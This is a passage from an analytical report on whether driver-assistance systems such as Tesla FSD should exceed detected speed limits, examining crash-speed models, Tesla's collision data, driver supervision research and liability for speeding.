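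New York can also handle such roads without giving every driver a margin. Where traffic normally runs far above the limit, as on the Brooklyn Bridge, the city can program an exception until engineers have slowed the traffic. Unlike a driver's offset, the exception applies only to that stretch, and the city decides where to allow it based on measured speeds.

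## Whether driving with faster traffic is safer than keeping the limit

Many people think keeping up with faster traffic is safer than holding it up by keeping to the limit. Tesla used a version of this argument in Europe when it asked regulators to let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

A faster car needs more distance to stop and hits harder. But a car that matches the speed of surrounding traffic has fewer encounters with other cars, because fewer drivers need to overtake it. Which effect matters more depends on the road.

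### When all the traffic speeds up

Most research on speed and crashes concerns the average speed of all the traffic on a road. Nilsson's 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, sets out the best-known formula:

crashes after = crashes before × (average speed after / average speed before)ⁿ

The exponent *n* is larger for more serious crashes. Nilsson used the laws of physics to propose 2 for all crashes with injuries, 3 for fatal and serious ones, and 4 for fatal ones. The Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* gives the resulting rule of thumb that when average speed rises by 1%, injury crashes rise by about 2% and fatal crashes by about 4%.

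In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) found no sign that speed matters less now than it did in Nilsson's data, although cars have become much safer since then. They reviewed studies published after 2000 in which a new speed limit or new enforcement had changed the average speed. Their best estimates of the exponent are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. If all traffic sped up by 10%, deaths would rise by 69% and injury crashes by 45%.

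These exponents are uncertain because they come from only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, which the researchers grouped by speed before fitting a curve. A plain weighted average of the same estimates gives exponents of 4.4 and 2.4, or 52% more deaths and 26% more injury crashes for the same 10% increase in speed. Results from individual studies vary far more. At 1,952 British speed camera sites, the average speed fell from 54.5 to 50.7 km/h and injury crashes fell by 16%, which implies an exponent of about 2.4. On 12,858 km of Swedish road, a drop in speed from 87.7 to 84.7 km/h came with 41% fewer deaths, which would require an exponent of 15.

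The model is weakest at motorway speeds. With the fastest roads included, the estimates imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would prevent over 95% of deaths. Elvik and colleagues consider this implausible, so they based their preferred exponents on roads where the initial traffic speed was 95 km/h or less.

A second formula, the exponential model, fits the data about as well. In the power model, 10% more speed has the same effect on every road, but in the exponential model the effect depends on how many km/h are added, so a 10% offset matters more on a fast road. Raising the average speed from 30 to 33 km/h would increase deaths by 27%, while raising it from 90 to 99 km/h would roughly double them.

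### From all the traffic to one car

None of these percentages is the extra risk to a driver who chooses a 10% offset. If one car in 20 drives 10% faster, the average speed rises by only 0.5%, and the power model predicts about 3% more deaths on that road. The model does not estimate how many of those extra deaths would involve the faster cars. It is also based on studies in which everyone's speed changed together, whereas a single faster car differs in speed from the cars around it.

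Research on individual drivers also suggests that faster cars crash more, though this evidence is less reliable. In three Australian studies, researchers compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the same places. In the 1997 study, 29 of the 234 cars in the 60 km/h group had crashed, compared with 9 of the 15 in the 75 km/h group. These are shares of the sample, not a driver's chance of crashing. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed the three studies and found a curve of the same shape as the one for all traffic, with an exponent between 2.3 and 3.5 depending on the method. At 3.5, a car going 10% faster would have about 40% more crashes.

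Ezra Hauer criticized the Australian studies for not controlling for who was driving. People who drive fast may also follow too closely or take other risks. The software in an assisted car, however, may set the same speed for a cautious owner and a reckless one. Some of the extra risk in the Australian data would then not apply to a car that merely drives faster.

### The theory that differences in speed cause crashes

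The case for keeping up with traffic goes back to a 1964 study by David Solomon, which covered 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural American highway. Solomon compared the speeds of crashed cars, estimated in accident records, with speeds measured at representative places on the same roads. The Federal Highway Administration describes the result as a U-shaped curve, with crash rates lowest near the average traffic speed and higher for cars going much slower or much faster.

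If the left side of that curve is right, driving at 100 while others do 115 is dangerous. Charles Lave went further in 1985 and argued that highway deaths depended more on variation in speed than on average speed.

Critics object mainly to the left side of Solomon's curve, where slower cars have more crashes. Many of the slow cars in his data may have been slow because they were turning or had just pulled out of a side road. A car hit from behind while braking to 15 mph for a driveway counts as a slow car in the data, but its crash is weak evidence about the risk of driving steadily at the limit. According to *How do speed differences affect road safety*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, faster-than-average cars have a higher crash risk, while slower-than-average cars have neither a higher nor a lower one.

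Roads with more varied speeds tend to have more crashes. *Speed and speeding* (Van den Berghe, van Schagen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission, cites Mohammed Quddus's study of motorways in and around London. When speed differences rose by 1% and the average speed stayed the same, crashes rose by 0.3%. *Speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2014) also links greater variation to more accidents, but concludes that it was not yet possible to express the relationship in a formula.

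But this pattern can appear even if differences in speed are harmless in themselves. Suppose each car's crash risk depends only on its own speed and is proportional to that speed to the power of 3.5. If half the cars slow from 100 to 90 km/h and the other half speed up to 110, the average speed stays at 100, but crashes rise by about 4% because the faster cars' risk rises more than the slower cars' risk falls. A researcher would find more crashes where speeds vary more. Slowing the fast cars would prevent some of them, but speeding up the slow cars to 110 would cause more, even though it would also remove the variation.

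### Restraining only some vehicles

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre told the September 2023 UN meeting, where ETSC and the carmakers disagreed about driver control, that large differences in speed between vehicles on the same road led to more crashes. It therefore concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing only selected ones, according to UNECE's record. This supported letting drivers of assisted cars choose their speed, and France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom gave their own reasons for doing so. Norway replied that Level 2 systems are a bridge to full automation and that postponing the question of speed limits would not help. Sweden withheld its final view until it could assess the system as a whole.

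The Centre's conclusion is plausible as a comparison, since slowing all drivers improves safety more than slowing a few. But this does not show that slowing a few is useless or harmful, and whether it increases variation in speed depends on the traffic.

Suppose traffic averages 90 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 80. If one car in ten switches to exactly 80 and the others carry on as before, the average falls to 89. If the standard deviation of speeds (a measure of spread) was 10 km/h, it stays almost the same, because many other cars were already doing 80. If it was 5 km/h, it grows by 12%. In that more uniform traffic, Quddus's figure would give nearly 4% more crashes from the extra variation, and the power model about 4% fewer injury crashes from the lower average. This rough calculation combines results from different roads, but even in uniform traffic it does not show a clear harm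 from keeping to the limit.

Limiters hold European lorries to 90 km/h, while the cars around them may legally drive at 120 or 130. An evaluation cited in the Florence School of Regulation's *Conclusions of the Executive Seminar on Speed and Speed Management* (2020) found that the limiters cut fatal motorway crashes involving lorries by about 9% and serious-injury crashes by about 4%. The seminar's participants still listed the speed gap between lorries and faster cars as a concern. The percentages would not carry over to cars, because a lorry's greater mass means it benefits more from a lower speed. Even so, the reduction in crashes is hard to reconcile with the idea that holding some vehicles below the speed of the rest makes a motorway more dangerous.

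The argument about selected vehicles also weakens as assisted cars become more common. A single car in 50 that keeps to the limit has to fit in with the other 49, but if half of all cars keep to it, they largely set the speed of the traffic, especially on roads with one lane in each direction.

Traffic can also be a poor guide to a sensible speed. *Speed Limit* (He, Nanni and colleagues, 2023) measured speeds on one road segment in each of five countries. In free-flowing traffic, more than 80% of drivers exceeded the limit on the Italian, Japanese and American segments, compared with about 10% on the Chinese one. On the Italian segment, where the limit was 50 km/h, 45.3% were more than 30 km/h over it, so a car that kept up with the faster half of traffic would have been doing nearly 80 km/h. That limit was unusually low for the type of road, and one segment cannot represent a whole country.

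Human drivers also often overestimate how fast others are going, as Van den Berghe and colleagues note, and so speed up to match traffic that is slower than they think. A car that measures the speed of nearby cars would avoid this mistake, but it would still speed when they do.

### What a few kilometres per hour do to a stop

A pedestrian who steps into the road does not benefit from a car's matching the speed of the traffic. What matters then is how far the car travels before it stops. That is the braking distance worked out earlier plus the distance covered while the driver reacts:

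stopping distance = speed × reaction time + braking distance

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres before the brakes come on and 14 metres while braking, so it stops in about 35 metres. A car at 55 km/h travels 23 metres before the brakes come on. It then has only 12 metres to brake before the point where the first car stopped, and it is still doing about 30 km/h when it gets there. A car at 75 km/h has just over 3 metres to brake and passes the same point at about 71 km/h.

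The table repeats the calculation for other limits. It uses the old and new maximum offsets in Tesla's European system, except for the motorway, where it uses only the 10% offset.

| Limit (km/h) | Car's speed (km/h) | Offset | Speed where a car at the limit would have stopped (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 10% | 20 |
| 30 | 45 | 50% | 45 |
| 50 | 55 | 10% | 30 |
| 50 | 75 | 50% | 71 |
| 100 | 110 | 10% | 53 |

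In a 30 zone, the car doing 45 has not begun to brake by the time it reaches the pedestrian.

Estimates of the risk of death in such impacts vary widely. Van den Berghe and colleagues report one set of figures in which about 90% of pedestrians and cyclists survive being hit at 30 km/h but only 20% survive at 50 km/h, and another in which the risk of death is 38% at 70 km/h and 61% at 80 km/h. The two sets cannot both be right for the same kind of collision, but both show the risk rising steeply with speed. French crash research cited in the same report also found a steep rise, with a pedestrian's risk of dying doubling between 30 and 40 km/h.

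An assisted car may react faster than a person. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it would stop from 55 km/h in about 24 metres, less than the 35 metres the human driver needs from 50 km/h. Supporters of FSD could fairly say that a quick-reacting car slightly over the limit is safer than a slow-reacting driver who obeys it. But the same car would stop from 50 km/h in 21 metres, and from 55 km/h it would still be moving at about 25 km/h at that point. Better reactions make the car safer at any speed, so they justify using the assistance but not letting it speed.

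### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla's main evidence for European regulators is a comparison of collision rates from January to October 2025, published on its *Article 39* web page. It compares North American cars driving with FSD on Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer against two groups of Teslas driven manually. One group has active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and the other consists mainly of early Model S and Model X cars without them.

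The table shows major collisions per million miles. Major collisions are the more severe of Tesla's two categories. Both manual columns are for cars with active safety features. Arterial roads are main roads for through traffic, and urban collectors are busy roads within a town.

| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
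| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

In North America, cars on FSD had 45% fewer major collisions per mile on highways than the manually driven cars with active safety, and 40% to 69% fewer on other roads. The gap is even larger when FSD is compared with the cars without active safety, which had 0.643 major collisions per million highway miles. But those cars are much older, so the comparison also reflects a decade of progress in car design.

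The advantage is smaller against European drivers. On highways the two rates are practically equal, with a ratio of 1.00 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.21. On local access roads the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Tesla nevertheless states in its summary that FSD outperforms European manual driving on every class of road, which is true for minor collisions, where FSD's rates are 13% to 29% lower.

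The transatlantic comparison may understate FSD's safety. Manual drivers have far more collisions per mile in North America than in Europe, so FSD matched the European highway rate on more dangerous roads. It might do better in Europe, but the American figures are not enough to estimate by how much.

A more basic problem, which Tesla acknowledges, is that its fleet figures do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Owners also choose when to turn FSD on, so if they drive manually in snow or through roadworks, the manual group includes more of the difficult miles. Splitting the results by type of road removes only part of this bias. The cars in the manual group can also have older hardware. Because drivers supervise FSD and take over when it errs, the FSD rates reflect both the software and the driver.

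Tesla's trained staff also drove nearly 1 million miles with FSD in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would be expected to have about 0.25 major collisions and 0.8 minor ones over the same distance and mix of roads, so zero is unsurprising. Tesla's staff also had no collisions in almost 2 million miles of manual driving.

Only one of Tesla's studies deals directly with exceeding the limit. Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet in which the software had raised its own maximum above the detected limit and the car was exceeding that limit near other traffic. It left out the slowest cases, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median, but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

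Tesla compared speeds, not crashes, so the result shows that the car usually stays with the traffic but not that doing so is safe. The test is also easy to pass, because a sample needed only one other vehicle, ahead or behind. If that vehicle is directly ahead, its speed is the median, and a car following it cannot go faster for long. The test did not cover empty roads.

Tesla presents the function as a correction for wrongly detected limits, which is a better reason for it than keeping up with traffic. If the car has detected too low a limit, following traffic at the real one is legal and sensible. But Tesla does not report how many of the samples involved a wrong limit. In the rest, the car was exceeding the real limit along with the surrounding traffic.

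### Separating the speed setting from the rest of the car

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the speed setting on crashes. Tesla's collision figures compare FSD as a whole with driving by hand, so they combine the effects of its speed, steering, braking and supervision. A system could have fewer collisions than a human driver because it can't be distracted by a phone, and could have fewer still if it kept to the limit. The trials of intelligent speed assistance did isolate the effect of a limiter, but they measured speeds rather than crashes involving assisted cars.

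Tesla's data are also poor evidence about the speed profiles that replaced the driver's maximum speed setting. Tesla removed that setting in the United States in October 2025, the last month in the figures, so nearly all the FSD miles come from cars whose drivers could still set a maximum. In October, the rate of major collisions with FSD on highways was 0.15 per million miles, up from 0.11 in the previous quarter. But the rate for manual driving with active safety also rose, from 0.19 to 0.27, so the season or the traffic may explain the change.

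A proper test would randomly assign otherwise identical cars different speed ceilings, such as the detected limit for half and 10% above it for the rest. If the faster group drove 10% faster and had 40% more crashes, as the higher Australian estimate suggests, researchers would need about 140 major collisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At FSD's collision rate on urban collector roads, that would take about 360 million miles per group. Tesla's North American customers drove 423 million miles with FSD on such roads in the ten months of its data, so the company has enough cars to run the experiment in under two years.

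### Motorways, country roads and streets

The case for matching traffic is strongest on motorways. They have no pedestrians or oncoming cars, and the London evidence on speed variation comes from this kind of road. A car travelling at 110 km/h approaches one travelling at 100 km/h at only 10 km/h. A small margin above the limit might therefore do little harm in dense, fast traffic.

Even there, the evidence does not show that exceeding the limit makes the car safer. Matching the fast lane also increases the speed difference with the slow lane. A car doing 120 km/h is 30 km/h faster than lorries doing 90, and a 10% offset raises that difference to 42 km/h.

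On country roads without a central barrier, a faster car risks a head-on crash. Participants in the Florence School of Regulation seminar recommended a maximum of 70 or 80 km/h on such roads. France lowered the limit on them from 90 to 80 km/h in 2018, and deaths fell by 12%. A car that keeps to the limit may prompt drivers behind it to overtake dangerously, but the power model, whose exponents come largely from roads in this speed range, predicts that the slower car is safer.

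The seminar recommended a default limit of 30 km/h on streets where cars mix with pedestrians and cyclists. The argument for keeping up with faster traffic has almost no support there, because people are walking, cycling and parking, so speeds differ widely whatever the car does. The speed of traffic is also a poor guide, since many drivers exceed the limit. In recent European observations reported by Van den Berghe and colleagues, between 24% and 77% of car drivers did so on urban roads, depending on the country.

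A regulator could accept this distinction by allowing software to follow traffic above the detected limit only on motorways. Tesla's 708 samples came from both controlled-access roads and city streets.

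## Whether drivers can supervise a speed they did not choose

Tesla responds to complaints about speed by saying that the driver can take over at any time. That is true of every Level 2 system, but taking over only helps if the driver notices in time that the car is going too fast. A maximum speed set in advance still limits the car while the driver is looking away.

### Limiting speed in advance and correcting it afterwards

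Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in a 50 zone when the software starts to speed up, and the driver takes three seconds to react. The extra speed is

speed gained = acceleration × time until the driver acts

If a car travelling at the 50 km/h limit accelerates at 1 m/s² for three seconds, it reaches 61 km/h and covers 46 metres. If the driver then brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs another 1.5 seconds and 23 metres to return to 50 km/h, so it travels about 70 metres above the limit. If the driver instead looks at the touchscreen for six seconds while the car accelerates, it will be doing almost 72 km/h when they look up.

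If the driver has set a maximum of 55 km/h, the car stops accelerating after 1.4 seconds, and the excess stays at 5 km/h however long the driver takes to notice.

The driver has to notice the change, decide whether it is a mistake and then move a foot or hand. Setting a maximum can also shorten the decision. A driver who has set 55 and sees 58 on the display knows that something is wrong. With Tesla's Standard profile, which often exceeds the limit, the driver can see that 58 is illegal but can't tell whether the car will stay at that speed or accelerate to 70.

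A maximum speed set by the driver does not help once it is too high for the road. If the driver sets a maximum of 100 on a motorway and the car fails to detect a temporary limit of 60 at roadworks, the maximum stays at 100. The software may slow down for the cones and narrow lanes, whether or not a maximum is set. If it doesn't, the driver has to notice the roadworks.

### Why supervising is hard

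In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the rare times it moved two steps at once. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. A driver watching a car that nearly always picks a sensible speed has a similar task.

Another psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, described the wider problem in a 1983 paper called "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask those same people to monitor the machine, a task people do badly. The operators also lose practice, yet they have to take over in the most difficult situations. Bainbridge added that people cannot properly check a computer's decisions when it makes them faster than people can and from more information than they have.

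This last point is a problem for the argument that software should choose the speed because it takes more into account than a driver can. If the software does take more into account, the driver is poorly placed to judge the speed it chooses, and otherwise there is less reason to take the choice away from the driver.

*Overreliance* means trusting a system more than its abilities justify. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes how it can develop in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, IIHS followed volunteers who borrowed cars for a month, including ten who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. By the end of the month, those ten were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention while using Pilot Assist as at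 the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS calculated these figures after correcting errors in how it had coded the video.

The study had too few drivers (ten) for a precise estimate, but it recorded what they did instead of asking them. Respondents to the online survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* described themselves more favourably. They reported monitoring their car's performance most of the time, although they also reported doing more secondary tasks with the assistance on.

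A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 shows how severe overreliance can be. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. The Ford driver did not brake or steer, and was probably distracted by the navigation screen. A camera monitored the driver's attention, but each brief glance at the road reset its warning timer.

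A lower maximum would have made little difference in that crash, since the car was less than 5 mph over the limit. The crash matters because a driver who doesn't notice a stationary car in the lane ahead is unlikely to notice that the speed has gradually risen by 10 km/h.

*Mode confusion* means misjudging what the system is doing or which setting it is in. In FSD, an American driver may think the speed offset still limits the car, when it only triggers a warning. A driver may also forget having selected Hurry on the previous trip. Checking the screen does not always help, because it may show the wrong limit, as it often did in the Belgian test reported by Claims Journal.

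Overriding the system can also be dangerous. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house near Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026), the NTSB confirmed in its preliminary report that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A maximum speed for the assistance would not have prevented this, because pressing the accelerator overrides that limit.

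### Why drivers take over

Some drivers react to an imperfect system by watching it more closely. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of FSD (Supervised). Several turned FSD Beta off when they were tired, because supervising it took more concentration than driving themselves. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since drivers may watch a system less closely as it makes fewer mistakes.

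Some interviewees switched the assistance off to pass a slower vehicle, close a gap or make up time. Others took over to slow down because the car seemed to be approaching stopped traffic too fast. One driver attributed about 90% of disengagements to braking.

Another explained that the car brakes later than a person would, so the driver has to decide whether to wait. Waiting uses up the space the driver needs to stop. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), a car 50 metres from a queue can stop by braking at 4 m/s². If the driver waits one more second, only 30 metres remain, and stopping requires braking at nearly 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Drivers who want to avoid this have to intervene before they know whether the car would have braked. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of the disengagements may therefore have been unnecessary.

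Interviewed drivers also said that Autopilot switched itself off if they accelerated past a certain speed, which they put at between 80 and 90 mph, and some could not use it again until they had parked. One driver learned to switch it off before speeding past other cars and turn it back on afterwards. If a system locks drivers out for briefly exceeding its maximum speed, they may do without its help during the manoeuvre.

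Software updates were another reason. One driver tested each new version on the same stretches of road and stopped using it where it repeatedly behaved badly. Others stopped using a poor release and waited for the next one. Drivers who use profiles may also have to relearn, after an update, how fast the car will go.

These interviews cannot show how often speed leads drivers to take over, because Nordhoff and De Winter did not report how many people gave each reason. They recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the interviewees were men. Drivers could already set the speed in these cars, but some still took over because of it. Many of the complaints concerned late braking or hesitation at junctions, which a maximum speed setting cannot fix.

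The Porsche study by Schwager and colleagues gives better figures on how often drivers intervene. Its 17 drivers could also adjust the set speed, and they still intervened every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions reflected personal preference, 27.7% dealt with traffic situations the system could not handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected for wrong map or sensor information.

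All 17 drivers agreed that needing fewer interventions would make them more satisfied. Those who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions in situations the system was meant to handle. For other interventions it was −0.32, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that drivers may forgive a system for needing intervention in situations it was not designed to handle. With only 17 drivers, however, the difference between the last two correlations could also be due to chance. Dissatisfaction may also lead drivers to intervene more.

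Wang and Zhou studied takeovers using data from drivers whose cars had openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. In about two thirds of the recordings, the car's factory system was in control and openpilot only logged data. The researchers used time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds.

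In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is partly because the researchers selected cases in which the gap was already closing, and such a gap keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough. But it means the danger can keep growing after the driver has reacted.

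Wang and Zhou also modelled how drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the moments before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over if the car had let the vehicle ahead loom larger than the model predicted a human driver would. This suggests that people judge the car against what they would have done themselves. On an empty street, there is no vehicle ahead to provide this cue, so a driver will probably take longer to react when the car speeds up from 50 to 65.

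Studies of takeovers record only the problems that drivers noticed. If a car drove through a village 15 km/h too fast while its driver looked at the scenery, the incident would not appear in any of these figures. A high rate of interventions may therefore mean that the system drives badly or that its driver is paying attention.

### Drivers who set their own speed too high

The best evidence against leaving the speed to the driver comes from a study of 40 people in the Boston area, described in IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021). For about four weeks, each person drove either a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo that also had lane centring, making it a Level 2 car. Both cars let drivers set any speed. The published version, *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022), reports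 a 95% likelihood of speeding with adaptive cruise control and 96% with lane centring added, compared with 77% in manual driving.

Drivers also exceeded the limit by slightly more with the assistance on. The difference was largest on roads with a 55 mph limit, at a little over 1 mph. IIHS estimates that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, using a common formula that relates speed to crash outcomes. The study did not examine crashes, and the estimate leaves out possible benefits of the assistance, such as a longer following distance.

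IIHS attributes the speeding to drivers choosing a speed above the limit and leaving it there, or "set and forget". The buttons may have contributed, because they could change the set speed in steps of 5 mph. Someone who would drive at 62 mph by hand might set 65 instead of 60. Drivers also decided when to turn the assistance on, and may have used it more on trips or stretches where they would have driven fast anyway.

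The share of driving above the limit can be misleading on its own. If the limit is 100 km/h, a person whose speed varies between 90 and 110 when driving manually may be speeding half the time, while a car on cruise control at 102 is always speeding, but only by 2 km/h. A simulator study, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), found this pattern. When the researchers counted any speed above the limit as a violation, drivers complied with the limit less when using adaptive cruise control than without it. When they allowed a 5% margin, drivers complied more when using it, and almost completely. Earlier simulator studies cited in the paper also had conflicting results. One found faster driving with adaptive cruise control, and another found fewer violations.

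This probably explains only part of the gap between 95% and 77% in Boston, because those drivers also exceeded the limit by more.

Most drivers consider going 10 mph over the limit normal, according to a survey by AAA, the American motoring association, reported in Scripps News' *Most drivers think driving 10 mph over posted speed limits is normal* (2026). If drivers can choose any maximum, many will presumably choose one above the limit, and the car will then hold that speed more steadily than they would by hand.

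The Boston results are a better argument for restricting how far above the speed limit any control can take the car than for replacing the setting with profiles, because drivers can set and forget profiles too. IIHS also suggests this restriction, provided that it doesn't put risky drivers off using the assistance at all.

### When the limit drops at roadworks

A set speed is dangerous where the limit drops and neither the car nor the driver slows down. At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, another Ford using BlueCruise was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit had been reduced from 55 mph to 45. The Ford hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, killing both of their drivers.

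The NTSB found that the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and relying too heavily on the system. It listed the speed as a contributing cause, along with Ford's failure to integrate speed management properly with BlueCruise. At 45 mph, the Ford's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. The car would have taken 5 seconds to cover the last 100 metres instead of 3.1.

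The roadworks were only part of the problem, since 72 mph would have been 17 mph too fast even at the usual limit of 55. The car had a function that could tie its cruising speed to the posted limit, but Ford did not require drivers to use it with BlueCruise, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. With that setting, a car could drive at 65 mph if it detected the temporary 45 mph sign, or at 75 mph if it missed the sign and used the usual limit. NTSB wants Ford to choose tolerances that prevent excessive speeding and take account of the road and traffic.

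Temporary speed limits are hard to detect. Digital maps often lack them, and flickering electronic signs can look incomplete to a camera, according to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system built to find roadworks and read the temporary limits. The system found 96.5% of the roadworks in a set of test videos, but nearly a third of its detections were false alarms. In a separate test on 35 minutes of driving, it recognised only about 54% of the speed limits, but it never misread a number.

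A system that recognises roadworks more reliably than it reads their speed limits could still reduce the risk by slowing the car, or asking the driver to confirm the limit, as soon as it detects roadworks. A fixed maximum cannot do this, and a profile helps only if the software behind it slows the car. The Philadelphia crash is therefore evidence against relying on a driver's old setting. It does not support relying on the driver to correct the software either, because that driver did not react at all.

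### What this means for removing the setting

None of these studies compared an adjustable maximum with profiles. The Porsche and Boston drivers all had a set speed, and Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed Tesla owners before the company removed the set speed, so any conclusion about the removal has to be indirect.

The evidence is fairly strong that a driver's corrections are not enough to keep an assisted car's speed down. People pay less attention as they get used to the assistance, and even when they intervene, the danger may keep growing for another second. This supports setting a speed ceiling before the driver looks away, but it does not settle who should choose that ceiling. A manufacturer's cap just above the posted limit would limit the car in the earlier example to 55 as well as a driver's setting would. The driver's setting is most useful when the right speed is well below the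 posted limit for a reason the car cannot detect.

Some evidence also suggests that removing the setting leads to more interventions. In the forum discussion with Edphonse, the owner georgek43 recalls rarely disengaging FSD before the profiles arrived and reports doing so much more often now. Edphonse had to keep switching profiles to stay near the limit on a long trip, and could not set FSD to a lower speed to save battery, as the car sometimes recommends. These are two dissatisfied owners, but one would expect such problems when drivers can no longer adjust the speed directly.

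A maximum could also make drivers less attentive. Someone who knows the car cannot exceed 55 may stop checking the speedometer, and then miss the sign where the limit falls to 30. If this effect were large, a maximum could cause more harm at missed signs than it prevented elsewhere. An unpredictable car may keep its driver more alert, as it did for some FSD Beta users, but making the speed unpredictable on purpose would be a poor solution because it would also tire drivers and occasionally surprise them.

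### An experiment that would compare them

To compare the two controls, researchers would need to give drivers the same car with the same software and change only how they control the speed. They could randomly assign drivers to three groups:

- **Profiles only**, as in current American Teslas.
- **Profiles with a driver-set maximum**, which drivers could lower freely but raise no more than 10% above the detected limit.
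- **Profiles with a fixed cap** at 10% above the detected limit, which drivers could not change.

The third group is meant to separate the benefit of having a maximum speed from the benefit of choosing it. If drivers with a fixed maximum did as well as those who set their own, the main reasons to let drivers choose would be comfort and responsibility.

The drivers should use the cars for at least a month, because the Volvo drivers' attention changed over that time. Researchers would measure by how much and for how long each car exceeded the actual speed limit, using a survey of the roads rather than the car's own detection. They would also record where drivers looked and every profile change, pedal press and disengagement. Disengagements alone would be a misleading measure, because a system could have few of them when its drivers had stopped paying attention.

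At the end of the month, each driver would face staged events in a simulator. In one, the car would misread a sign in a 50 km/h zone and start accelerating from 50 towards 65 km/h. The driver-set maximum should help only if the driver has set it to a fixed speed, because a percentage offset or a cap would rise with the misread limit. In another, the car would miss a temporary limit at roadworks, to test whether drivers with a ceiling had become less watchful. A third would imitate a software update by making the Standard profile 5 km/h faster without telling the driver.

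The number of drivers a study needs depends on how much their reaction times vary. If reaction times had a standard deviation of two seconds, researchers would need about 63 drivers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a one-second difference in average reaction time.

After October 2025, Tesla's older Hardware 3 cars kept the driver-set maximum speed, while its newer cars lost it. Tesla may already have the data to check whether speeding and interventions changed more in the newer cars than in the older ones over the same months. However, the newer cars also received a different version of the driving software, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of the speed control. Tesla could isolate that effect by restoring the maximum for a random half of the newer cars.

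## Who answers when the car speeds

On 21 July 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver's defence became TechRadar's headline, *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The officer replied that "you can blame the car all you want" (Kathie J, 2026, *Colorado man blames speeding on Tesla autopilot*). The driver also demanded a supervisor, according to Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph*. The police department published the video with the comment "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver."

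Electrek identifies the system as FSD, although the driver named Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. The police did not need to determine which it was, because to prove speeding they generally have to show who was driving and that the car exceeded the limit, but not why. Canadian police took the same view of a more extreme case in 2020. According to the RCMP, the federal police force, officers in Alberta found a Model S travelling at over 140 km/h with both front seats fully reclined and both occupants apparently asleep. After an officer switched on the emergency lights, the car sped up to exactly 150 km/h. The police charged the 20-year-old driver with speeding, even though the car appeared to be driving itself.

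Tesla's position matches that of the police. The company tells owners in the manual for its current American cars that they can override FSD whenever they are uncomfortable or unsure what it will do. It adds, "You are driving Model S at all times," which makes the driver the one who is speeding when the car exceeds the limit. But Phil Duan, a Tesla engineer, described the system differently in a 2024 post reproduced by Magid. He wrote that FSD treats almost all user inputs as errors and "will just do the right thing", including choosing the most appropriate speed. A driver who believed this would have little reason to check the speedometer.

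### Fines, negligence and defects

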